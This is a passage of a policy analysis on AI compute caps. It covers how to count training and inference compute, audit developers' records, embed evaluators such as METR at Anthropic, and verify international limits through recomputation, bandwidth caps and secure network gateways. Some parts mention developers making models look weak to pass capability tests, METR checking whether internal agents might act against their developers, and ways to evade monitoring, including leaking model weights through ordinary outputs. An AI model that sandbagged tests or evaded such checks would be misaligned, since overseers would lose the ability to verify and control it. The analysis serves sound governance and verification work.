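- Gaming becomes a bigger problem, since a developer can gain much more by evading a ban than by avoiding paperwork.
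- The weak link between compute and risk counts heavily against a cap meant to keep dangerous models from existing. It counts less against one meant to slow the whole field, because such a cap does not need to identify which models are dangerous.

The regulator's purpose also determines how the figure should change over time. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the figure would have to rise as training runs grow four- to fivefold a year. A cap meant to hold capability steady has to fall as algorithms improve. If a law used 10²⁶ FLOP for both purposes, the regulator would soon need a separate figure for each.

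### Ways to handle an uncounted input

A regulator has six main options, which it can combine.

| Response | Where it fits best | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the input out openly | Computation by users after release | The cap permits more than its figure suggests | Everything gained through that input |
| Assign a conservative default | Gaps in otherwise good records | Developers with poor records lose part of their allowance | Inputs with no known maximum |
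| Adjust the cap on a schedule | Algorithms and data quality | Harmless runs become illegal if the assumed rate is too high | Sudden breakthroughs |
| Add a capability measure | Several inputs acting together | Testing, with firm results only once a model exists | Abilities the tests do not cover |
| Prohibit the channel | Distillation from other companies' models | Loss of legitimate uses | Ideas and covert copying |
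| Require disclosure | Inputs the developer knows about | Exposure of trade secrets | Disclosure restrains nothing by itself |

A cap can leave an input out, as current laws do with inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all the threshold regimes it compared attach duties to training compute and not to inference. Erben and colleagues deliberately leave inference out, arguing that a rule for developers should not count it because other companies and users decide how much computation a released model uses. They do count inference that is part of training. Leaving an input out openly is honest and takes little work, but the regulator should publish an estimate of the input's size alongside the cap. Otherwise the public may believe that a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP freezes capability, when it could permit nine times as much effective compute two years later.

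### Conservative defaults

Emissions trading offers a model for filling gaps in records. Power plants in the US Acid Rain Program need an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, so a plant could gain if its monitor failed during the dirtiest hours. The monitoring rules in 40 CFR Part 75 remove this advantage by prescribing substitute values that rise as the monitor becomes less reliable. If the monitor has worked at least 95% of the time and the gap lasts no more than 24 hours, the plant enters the average of the hours before and after. If the monitor has worked less than 80% of the time, the plant must enter the highest concentration it could emit.

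The same approach would work for missing utilisation records. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100 chips for 100 days, and its logs show 40% utilisation but are missing ten days. If the regulator assumes 40% for the missing days too, the total is 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it assumes 60%, the top of the usual range, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁶. If it assumes the chips ran at their peak rate on those days, the total is 3.9 × 10²⁶, about 15% more than the first figure. A higher total uses up more of the developer's allowance, which gives it a good reason to keep better logs. For chips that run several jobs in different number formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend a similar default, in which the auditor uses the peak rate for the smallest format. This may overstate the total but will not understate it.

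Such defaults work for chimneys and chips because both have physical limits, but an algorithm has no comparable maximum. The most cautious reading of Ho and colleagues' range, a 50-fold yearly gain, would require cutting the cap to 1/2,500 of its original level after two years. If the true gain were threefold a year, a cut to one ninth would have been enough, so the cap would be almost 280 times lower than necessary. A default can also be conservative for one purpose and lax for another. Counting a distilled model's teacher in full prevents underreporting but penalises a developer that used the teacher for only a few examples.

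### Combining training and inference compute

Using more compute to answer each question can partly replace more training. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. It reproduced a pattern from earlier experiments, in which each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

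Adding training compute to the compute used for a single answer would hide the effect of the answer's compute. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might use 10¹² FLOP on an ordinary answer and 10¹⁵ on a difficult one, but neither would visibly change the sum. The compute for all the model's answers combined would be large, but it would mostly reflect how often people use the model.

Combining the logarithms avoids both problems. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes converting inference compute above the most economical level into an equivalent amount of training compute. In its example, three orders of magnitude of extra inference are worth about two of training. With that exchange rate, the combined score would be

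S = log₁₀ T + ⅔ × log₁₀(I/I₀)

T is training compute, I is the inference compute for one task, and I₀ is the economical amount for that task. Suppose the cap is S = 27 and a developer has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The second term may then be at most 1, so the model may use about 32 times the economical amount on a task. At 1,000 times, its score would be 28, which is over the cap and the same as that of a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP and using the economical amount of inference compute.

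The exchange rate is hard to set because it depends on the task and on how the developer uses the extra computation. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare two ways of using repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem 60% of the time and another kind 40% of the time, each with a single possible wrong answer. If it makes five attempts and a perfect checker picks out any correct one, its average success rate rises from 50% to about 96%. If it takes a majority vote instead, it improves on the first kind and gets worse on the second, so the average stays at 50%. The same fivefold increase in compute can therefore raise the average success rate greatly or not at all. A single exchange rate would be too lenient for programming, where tests can often identify a correct answer, and too strict for questions that nobody can check.

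A user could also divide one task into a thousand requests and compare the answers outside the developer's system. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* argues that extra inference makes every interaction more expensive, which discourages developers from using it as a loophole. This argument is persuasive for a public chatbot with millions of users, but less so for a company that uses the model on a few valuable research problems. The combined score would therefore be most useful for internal use, where the developer controls the whole task and holds its records.

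### Lowering the cap on a schedule

To hold effective compute constant, a regulator has to divide the cap by *g* every year. If it instead lets effective compute double each year while efficiency triples, the cap must fall by a third each year, since 3 × ⅔ = 2. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the cap must fall by two thirds.

An error in the assumed rate compounds. If the regulator plans for threefold annual gains and the true figure is sixfold, developers will have four times the intended effective compute after two years. If it makes the opposite mistake, they will have a quarter of the intended amount. Erben and colleagues add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so even a correct average rate could be badly wrong in any given year. Epoch AI doubts that simple updates would be enough, because developers are changing the kinds of training they do as well as its efficiency.

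A falling cap also constrains many more developers. After five years of sixfold annual gains, a cap that began at 10²⁷ FLOP would be 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Based on the European Commission's example of a run on H100 chips, a developer could exceed this with about $150,000 of computing time at $2 per chip-hour. The regulator would have to watch thousands of companies and universities instead of a handful of frontier developers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

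Calero would let caps rise slowly instead. While a strict cap is in force, chips and algorithms keep improving, which widens the gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build. He calls this gap an overhang. It makes cheating more rewarding, brings the forbidden capabilities within reach of more actors, and may cause progress to jump if the regulator lifts the cap. A slowly rising cap reduces this pressure but gives up the aim of holding capability still. If efficiency triples each year, a cap that rises by 50% a year would let effective compute grow 4.5-fold annually. That is still much slower than recent growth, since training compute alone has grown four- to fivefold a year.

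### Capability backstops

Measuring a model's capabilities captures the effects of many inputs that a compute cap doesn't count, including better algorithms, better data and distillation. A law could restrict any model that exceeds either the compute cap or a stated level on a set of tests. The EU already supplements its compute threshold in a similar way, since the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests adding evaluations, or counting reinforcement learning and inference, to answer the objection that training compute is now a weaker indicator of capability.

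Test results can also give a rough estimate of the missing contribution. In Ho and colleagues' equation, scoring 0.3 units above what a model's declared compute predicts is equivalent to using about six times as much compute. The lowest and highest of their three estimates of *k* give about 12 times and 4.5 times, respectively. The calculation doesn't show whether the gain came from a clever algorithm, a hidden teacher model or an undeclared training run, so it justifies asking questions but doesn't prove a violation.

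The same data could warn a regulator that progress in the field was speeding up despite a cap. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months under moderate noise. But when there had been no acceleration, their method reported one 38% of the time on average. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for opening an inquiry, but it is far too high for tightening a cap automatically.

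Capability limits also have a timing problem. A compute cap can stop a training run before it starts, but a capability test needs a model, and by then the developer may already have the capability the law was meant to prevent. Testing partly trained versions would help if capabilities grew gradually. The tests also have to include the tools that real users have. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without them, with the same training compute. A developer that wanted to stay under a capability limit would also have a reason to make its model look weak, whereas developers usually have an incentive to train for high scores.

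### Closing a channel

Distillation from another company's model is the uncounted input best suited to a ban, since it requires access to that model. Its value can be far out of proportion to the compute it uses. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports an estimate by IFP of how much Chinese developers gain from it. Leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. If the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, closing half of it would be worth about as much as quadrupling a developer's compute (since 4 × 4 = 16). The 6.5 months is a rough figure because IFP had little evidence from which to derive it.

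Generating the copied answers takes few operations compared with a training run. ChinaTalk describes a campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, that collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating them all took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule that counted all of these operations would still miss nearly all of the benefit of training on the answers.

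Anthropic and OpenAI already try to stop other developers from training on their models' outputs by hiding the models' full reasoning and looking for signs of mass copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures cut the amount of harvested data by 90–99%, but the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers offer access through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. When a model writes software, the customer can see its edits and commands, and another developer can train on those without seeing the reasoning.

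A legal ban would add penalties, and would be easier to enforce against a domestic company under a cap than against a foreign one outside it. The ban would also block ordinary uses, such as a hospital training a small model on a large model's summaries. Open weights are harder to control because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. A ban on building from open models could bind a large developer, whose staff might report violations, but it would do little to stop anonymous users. As for ideas, Calero thinks restricting the research of companies, start-ups and academics would require very significant enforcement and carry a very large opportunity cost.

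### Requiring disclosure

Disclosure can make the other responses more accurate, though it can't keep a developer below a limit. Calero suggests governments might require companies to report their evaluations, how they divide compute internally, and how much AI speeds up their research. A regulator could also ask for the sources of training data, any outside models used as teachers, and major changes in training methods. Companies would be reluctant to reveal such changes even in confidence, because a method that halves the compute needed can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor.

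Much of the uncertainty about algorithmic progress comes from *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from Meta's models because they lacked enough data on others. The most useful disclosure might therefore be a small set of test results from each capped developer. A regulator could require the developer to train several small models of different sizes every year with its current methods and report their compute and test scores. The reports would show how fast the developer's efficiency was growing, and the regulator could base the cap's schedule on that rate. The small models would still understate any improvement that works only at large scale. A developer could also keep its best methods out of the exercise, so auditors would have to check that the small models and the main training runs used the same code.

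## What can auditors establish from records and access?

A government that caps compute within its own borders can order developers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers to hand over their records, and it can prosecute anyone who falsifies them. Rival states have no such power over each other. A domestic auditor's main difficulty is that the developer writes many of the records itself, so she has to compare them with each other and with records that other people made for their own purposes.

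### Auditing a year of research compute

To check a developer's yearly compute total, an auditor would want its chip inventory, scheduler logs (the scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips), cloud invoices, and electricity records. The auditor would also want to examine a sample of jobs closely and interview staff. Each comparison between these sources can expose a different problem.

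| Sources compared | What a mismatch can reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and scheduler logs | Chips that ran jobs outside the logs | Repairs, idle chips |
| Chip inventory and cloud invoices | A leased cluster that appears in nobody's total | A contract that leaves responsibility unclear |
| Scheduler logs and cloud invoices | Rented chips that the developer left out | Reserved capacity that nobody used |
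| Scheduler logs and electricity records | Heavy computation while the chips were supposedly idle | Extra cooling on hot days |
| Scheduler logs and job samples | Research labelled as customer use | A job that changed its purpose |
| Job samples and staff interviews | A stated purpose that the people involved dispute | Poor memory, staff who have left |

Suppose the law allows 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of research compute a year. A developer has 100,000 H100 chips, 60,000 in its own data centre and 40,000 rented, and reports 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its chips could have run for a total of 876 million chip-hours. The scheduler logs contain 250 million chip-hours of research and 550 million of customer use. The research hours match the reported figure at 40% utilisation. However, the logs don't account for the remaining 76 million chip-hours.

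If the missing hours were also research, the total would be 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over the cap. The developer says the chips were idle or under repair. If they were all in its own data centre, running them would have used about 105 GWh by Epoch AI's method of estimating power, or 14% of what the site uses when every chip is busy. Idle chips draw some power too, so the difference between running them and leaving them idle would be smaller. Still, an electricity bill close to the site's maximum would be hard to explain if so many chips had not been running.

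Electricity records do little to reveal false labels. In this example, the developer would exceed the cap if more than about 31 million of the 550 million hours labelled as customer use, or 5.6%, were actually research. An auditor could pick 60 of these hours at random and examine the code and data of the jobs that used them. If 5.6% of the hours had false labels, she would have a 97% chance of picking at least one, provided she could recognise it. She should sample hours rather than jobs, because one large training run can use more compute than thousands of small experiments. One false label would justify a larger sample, though it would not prove that the developer had broken the cap.

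The result also depends on utilisation. At 45% instead of 40%, the same 250 million research hours come to slightly more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the auditor would need utilisation measurements from the chips.

A developer could also rewrite a year of scheduler logs before an audit. If it had to send the regulator a copy of each day's log that day, it would have to falsify the log before knowing which hours the auditor would examine.

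### Cloud providers as a second source

For the 40,000 rented chips, the cloud provider has its own record of which customer used which chips and for how long. The regulator should get this record directly from the provider. A developer that submitted its own invoices could leave out one provider, and if it also left that provider's chips out of its inventory and logs, the records it submitted would still match each other.

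With reports from all providers, the regulator can add up each customer's hours. It can also count hours rented through subsidiaries and resellers if providers have to establish who owns the companies that rent from them and who ultimately uses the chips. Providers should face their own penalties for false reports, since a provider may own shares in the developer it is reporting on.

Providers know less about what the computation is for. They may be able to tell that thousands of chips worked together at a steady load for six weeks, which suggests training, or that the load rose and fell with the time of day, which suggests customer use. Neither pattern is proof. A provider that sells the developer's model to its own clients has better evidence, because its billing records can confirm part of the developer's customer use.

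The 60,000 chips in the developer's own data centre leave no cloud record, so a developer that wanted to hide a workload would have reason to run it there. The best outside sources of information about those chips are the manufacturer, which knows how many it sold, and the electricity supplier.

### Whistleblowers and false labels

If a manager tells engineers to file experiments under a customer project, the label will be false but the chip count, invoices and electricity bill will all be correct. The auditor may not recognise the research in a small sample. But the engineers know what they ran, and some may tell a regulator if they won't lose their jobs or their shares in the company for doing so.

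Protecting whistleblowers makes false labels more likely to be detected. Suppose each person who knows about the labels independently has a 2% chance of reporting them in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is about 64% if 50 people know, but only about 10% if five do. Developers may need fewer people to falsify labels in future, as AI agents take over the work of launching and labelling computing jobs.

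California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks and report serious dangers to the public. A compute cap would also need to protect contractors, staff at cloud providers, and the engineers who run the scheduler, because they are more likely to notice a false label. Auditors could use their reports to choose which jobs to examine, which is much more efficient than drawing hours at random. The reports would not be proof, because an employee can misunderstand a job or hold a grudge.

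### Embedded auditors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded auditors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access close to an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information, such as compute and training information, because it is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to examine this material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

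Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld information. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, conducts a narrow review and needs permission to publish it.

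Under these terms, auditors could not check the architecture-based estimate of a training run if "model architecture" includes the number of active parameters. Without customer data, they might also be unable to tell whether a job labelled as customer use served customers. A regulator would have to insist on access to both the architecture and the customer data, at least for a random sample.

OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta let METR examine their most capable internal models. The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, and did not audit resources. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control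 over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which makes capture a risk. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, and METR accepts no payment for its work. But an evaluator that wants to keep its access still has a reason to avoid conflict with the company. A regulator could reduce this pressure by appointing and rotating the evaluators.

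Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. This objection is strong if the team has to find any serious problem anywhere in the company, but weaker for a narrow compute audit. If each of the 60 sampled hours took four hours to examine, six people could finish in a week.

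### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR had already begun a separate investigation at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. This speedup is much harder to measure than total compute. The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

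For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, data on code changes and spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers collected data and helped with the analysis. In a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR therefore had deep access but depended on the company's cooperation, whereas a state auditor could compel access and extract the records herself.

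METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

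Access to unreleased models raised METR's estimate. It was higher than Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the choice of method mattered more. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analytical choices, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If a law forbade companies to progress at more than twice their historical rate, an auditor could not tell from this evidence whether Anthropic had complied.

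The causes were even harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. In informal polls, some staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

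METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in progress. An auditor who checked only training compute could therefore have confirmed an accurate figure without noticing the acceleration.

The public cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but it acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how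 to go faster.

That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A regulator with the full report could test METR's conclusions, although the public would then have to trust the regulator.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one indicator. The public wording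 was consistent with that number but gave readers little idea how close it was to 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that the science is ready for much of the auditing now under discussion. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove. A yearly compute total is easier to audit, provided the law defines what counts. Auditors with the same chip logs should then reach similar figures, whereas experts could reasonably disagree about how much AI had accelerated research even if they all had METR's evidence.

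### Whole-Lab Inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) suggests that this kind of access could also support an agreement between rivals. It proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, worklogs, code and compute telemetry (automatic measurements of what the chips are doing). They could not change anything in these systems.

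Choussat and Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, are answering the objection that a slowdown must wait for tools that can verify compliance without exposing secrets. They accept that such tools are not yet robust against a determined state. Their case is that governments can do without them:

- AI companies already log their experiments and computing jobs, and most of them, Choussat and Khoja say, also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would mainly need permission to read existing systems.
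- Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capability research. They could also limit how long AI agents work on their own and prevent them from starting training runs.
- To find hidden projects, inspectors could compare chip makers' production and sales records with the compute that companies declare, and then check satellite images and electricity use.

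They point out that American and Russian inspectors verified nuclear disarmament for more than two decades by entering each other's bases and counting warheads.

The comparison with warheads is weakest on secrecy. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build a better one, but code and worklogs contain the methods that make an AI company competitive. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal these secrets through cyberattacks, bribed employees and ordinary staff turnover. They may be right about many individual secrets, but a thief has to find the valuable ones, whereas an inspector would have the entire collection and could ask staff to explain it. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from an American nonprofit that it invited, so it would presumably resist Chinese inspectors much more strongly.

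The leaks could also weaken the limits. If inspectors brought home a training method that needed half the compute, their country's developers could get twice the effective compute under the same cap. Choussat and Khoja think rivals would get similar methods through theft anyway. Even so, both sides would want to lower the cap as shared methods improved.

A large company would produce more records than human inspectors could review. If 5,000 employees each work 40 hours a week, their screen recordings amount to 200,000 hours a week. A hundred inspectors working the same hours could watch 2% of them, and would have no time left to review what the company's AI agents did. Choussat and Khoja suggest that either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones could search the records. The company's agents would be a poor check on the company, for the same reason that Claude is a poor judge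 of Anthropic's automation index. Outside agents would have to process the company's most sensitive data, which makes the secrecy problem worse.

Inspectors from a rival state are less likely than domestic auditors to become lenient because they hope for a job at the company, but their government could tell them to collect secrets or report false violations for political advantage. The agreement would need a process for settling disputes that lets both sides examine the same evidence.

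Whole-Lab Inspection is most convincing inside one country, where the government can punish inspectors who leak secrets and companies that hide records. Choussat and Khoja expect that a domestic version could start quickly after a political shock. An international version would still depend on finding the chips outside the inspected companies.

### Which oversight records can the same auditors check?

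Auditors who have access to payrolls, scheduler logs and code can also check many claims about human oversight. To check other claims, auditors need to watch people work or talk to them.

| Claim | What records can establish | What needs direct observation |
|---|---|---|
| "We employ 600 reviewers" | Whether 600 people with that title received wages | Whether reviewing is their main work |
| "A person approved every change" | Whether each released change has an approval from an employee's account | Whether that person read the change |
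| "Each review takes ten minutes" | Whether the timestamps leave enough time | Whether the reviewer spent that time on the change |
| "Reviewers can stop a release" | Whether the company released changes that they had rejected | Whether managers pressed them to approve |
| "No agent starts a training run alone" | Whether a person's account authorised each run | Whether that person understood what the run would do |

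Auditors should see the original answers to staff surveys. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. A regulator that received only the summary would not have found the missing answer. Surveys of how many hours staff spend on oversight could contain similar mistakes.

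Interviews are most useful when managers are absent. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA. An auditor could show a reviewer several changes she approved the previous week and ask what she checked, who set the deadline and what would have happened if she had refused. If several reviewers independently describe pressure to approve, the company has a problem that would not show up in its approval logs.

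Reviewers may take more care while someone is watching them. An embedded auditor who is in the office every day will probably affect their behavior less than an inspector on a short visit. She can also plant errors in the material they review, which tests them without direct observation.

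## How can compute limits be checked between parties that do not trust each other?

In an agreement between rival states, the government that should punish a developer's false reports may itself be hiding the violation. If the United States and China both promised to limit AI training, each would want evidence that the other could not easily forge, but neither would want to hand over its models, data or code to prove its own compliance.

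*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, divides the task in two. Inspectors have to establish that an operator's declared workloads are what it says they are, and that no large undeclared workloads exist, either in the gaps between declared jobs or on unreported chips. The paper considers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that verification does not intrude on smaller ones.

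### Compute accounting

Compute accounting connects the two halves of the task. Inspectors check that verified workloads add up to nearly all the capacity of the known chips, which leaves too little for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the basic idea, which takes four steps:

1. Inspectors count the chips in a data centre and multiply by the hours in the period.
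2. The operator declares every job, with the chips and hours it used.
3. Inspectors test the declarations, for example by repeating some of the work.
4. They subtract the verified chip-hours from the total and calculate the largest training run that would fit into the rest.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100 chips, which gives it 876 million chip-hours a year. Inspectors verify 95% of them, leaving 43.8 million unverified. To be cautious, they assume that a hidden run could reach 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range. At a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the unverified hours would be enough for a run of about 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The inspectors could therefore confirm that nobody had exceeded a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not a limit of 10²⁵.

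The share they need to verify depends heavily on the limit:

| Limit on a single run | Chip-hours that may stay unverified | Share that inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 468 million | 47% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 47 million | 94.7% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.7 million | 99.5% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 468,000 | 99.95% |

At 60% utilisation, the whole data centre would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five hours. If the limit were that low, inspectors would also need proof that chips were idle whenever the operator said they were. The operators of ten such data centres, each 95% verified, could hide a run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they could combine their unverified hours.

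An operator could declare a real job but exaggerate how long it took, so counting chip-hours is not enough. Suppose the declared jobs fill 800 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the same jobs could have run at 50%, they needed only 640 million chip-hours, and the other 160 million could have been used for a hidden run of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently each job could have run on that hardware, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Recomputation makes this harder to determine because it gives operators a legitimate reason to perform some operations twice.

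### Repeating part of the work

The most direct test of a declared training run is to repeat some of it:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data it used between one save and the next.
2. For each save, it sends the inspectors a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The hash does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if somebody changed them later.
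3. After training, the inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the saved parameters, repeats the training for that interval and compares the result with the next save.

Repeating 1% of the intervals takes about 1% of the original compute. The number of checks needed depends on how small a share of false records the inspectors want to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. In the example above, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 0.05% of the year's chip-hours. If each record covered the same number of hours, inspectors would need about 5,600 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

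Each side must be confident that the computer used for the test does not leak secrets or falsify results. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can physically guard. Rounding can also make the same calculation give slightly different results on different hardware, and an operator could exploit any tolerance inspectors allow for this. Cankaya and colleagues report progress on this problem for text generation, which is already exactly repeatable if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same.

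A successful repeat shows that the declared computation produces the declared model, but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors still need compute accounting. An operator might also design its code or data to pass the test while doing different work. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop ways to detect this.

### Recognising or restricting a type of workload

Inspectors could infer the type of work a computer is doing from measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory activity, without handling code or models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that this method, called workload classification, has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The users in those tests were not trying to mislead anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work.

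Even with honest operators, a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier correctly labels 95% of each type. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. That many false alarms would be tolerable for choosing which jobs to examine, but not for accusing another state of breaking an agreement.

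Scher and Thiergart think that restricting what the chips can do is more promising. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange gradients, the adjustments to its parameters, while chips that serve users mostly pass text in and out. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else.

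A rough calculation shows why this could work. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip in a large cluster generates 2,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, a group of 128 chips would send out about 1 MB per second. The gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 GB at two bytes each, so sending them once over a connection of that speed would take more than two days.

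The margin shrinks if the bandwidth limit must allow for formatting. Streaming services add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, and a connection fast enough to carry that could carry the gradients in just over an hour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a public training run that exchanged data between sites only once every 38 minutes, and warns that such methods make bandwidth limits less useful. A limit would have to be tight enough to make operators remove the formatting before text leaves a group.

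A group of 128 H100s could also train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Bandwidth limits therefore work better for preventing the largest runs than for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, so inspectors can compare what enters and leaves a data centre with the work its operator declares. Cankaya and colleagues designed a "Secure Gateway Device" that would do this without showing the inspectors the traffic itself:

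1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could contain a hidden message. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can use their timing as a code.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. The inspectors later choose hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work really produces them.

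Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The design uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in one fibre between two others. These let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors confirm that the operator has not altered the hashes. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that the gateway needs, so neither can choose them.

The gateway would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but would not detect the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 0.1 bits of information per token could still escape inside a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case, 200,000 chips generating text at full capacity could leak a 1 TB model at that rate in less than three days. Making text generation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. But a cap on research compute would be vulnerable to much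 smaller leaks, because the most valuable result of an experiment may simply be which of two training methods worked better.

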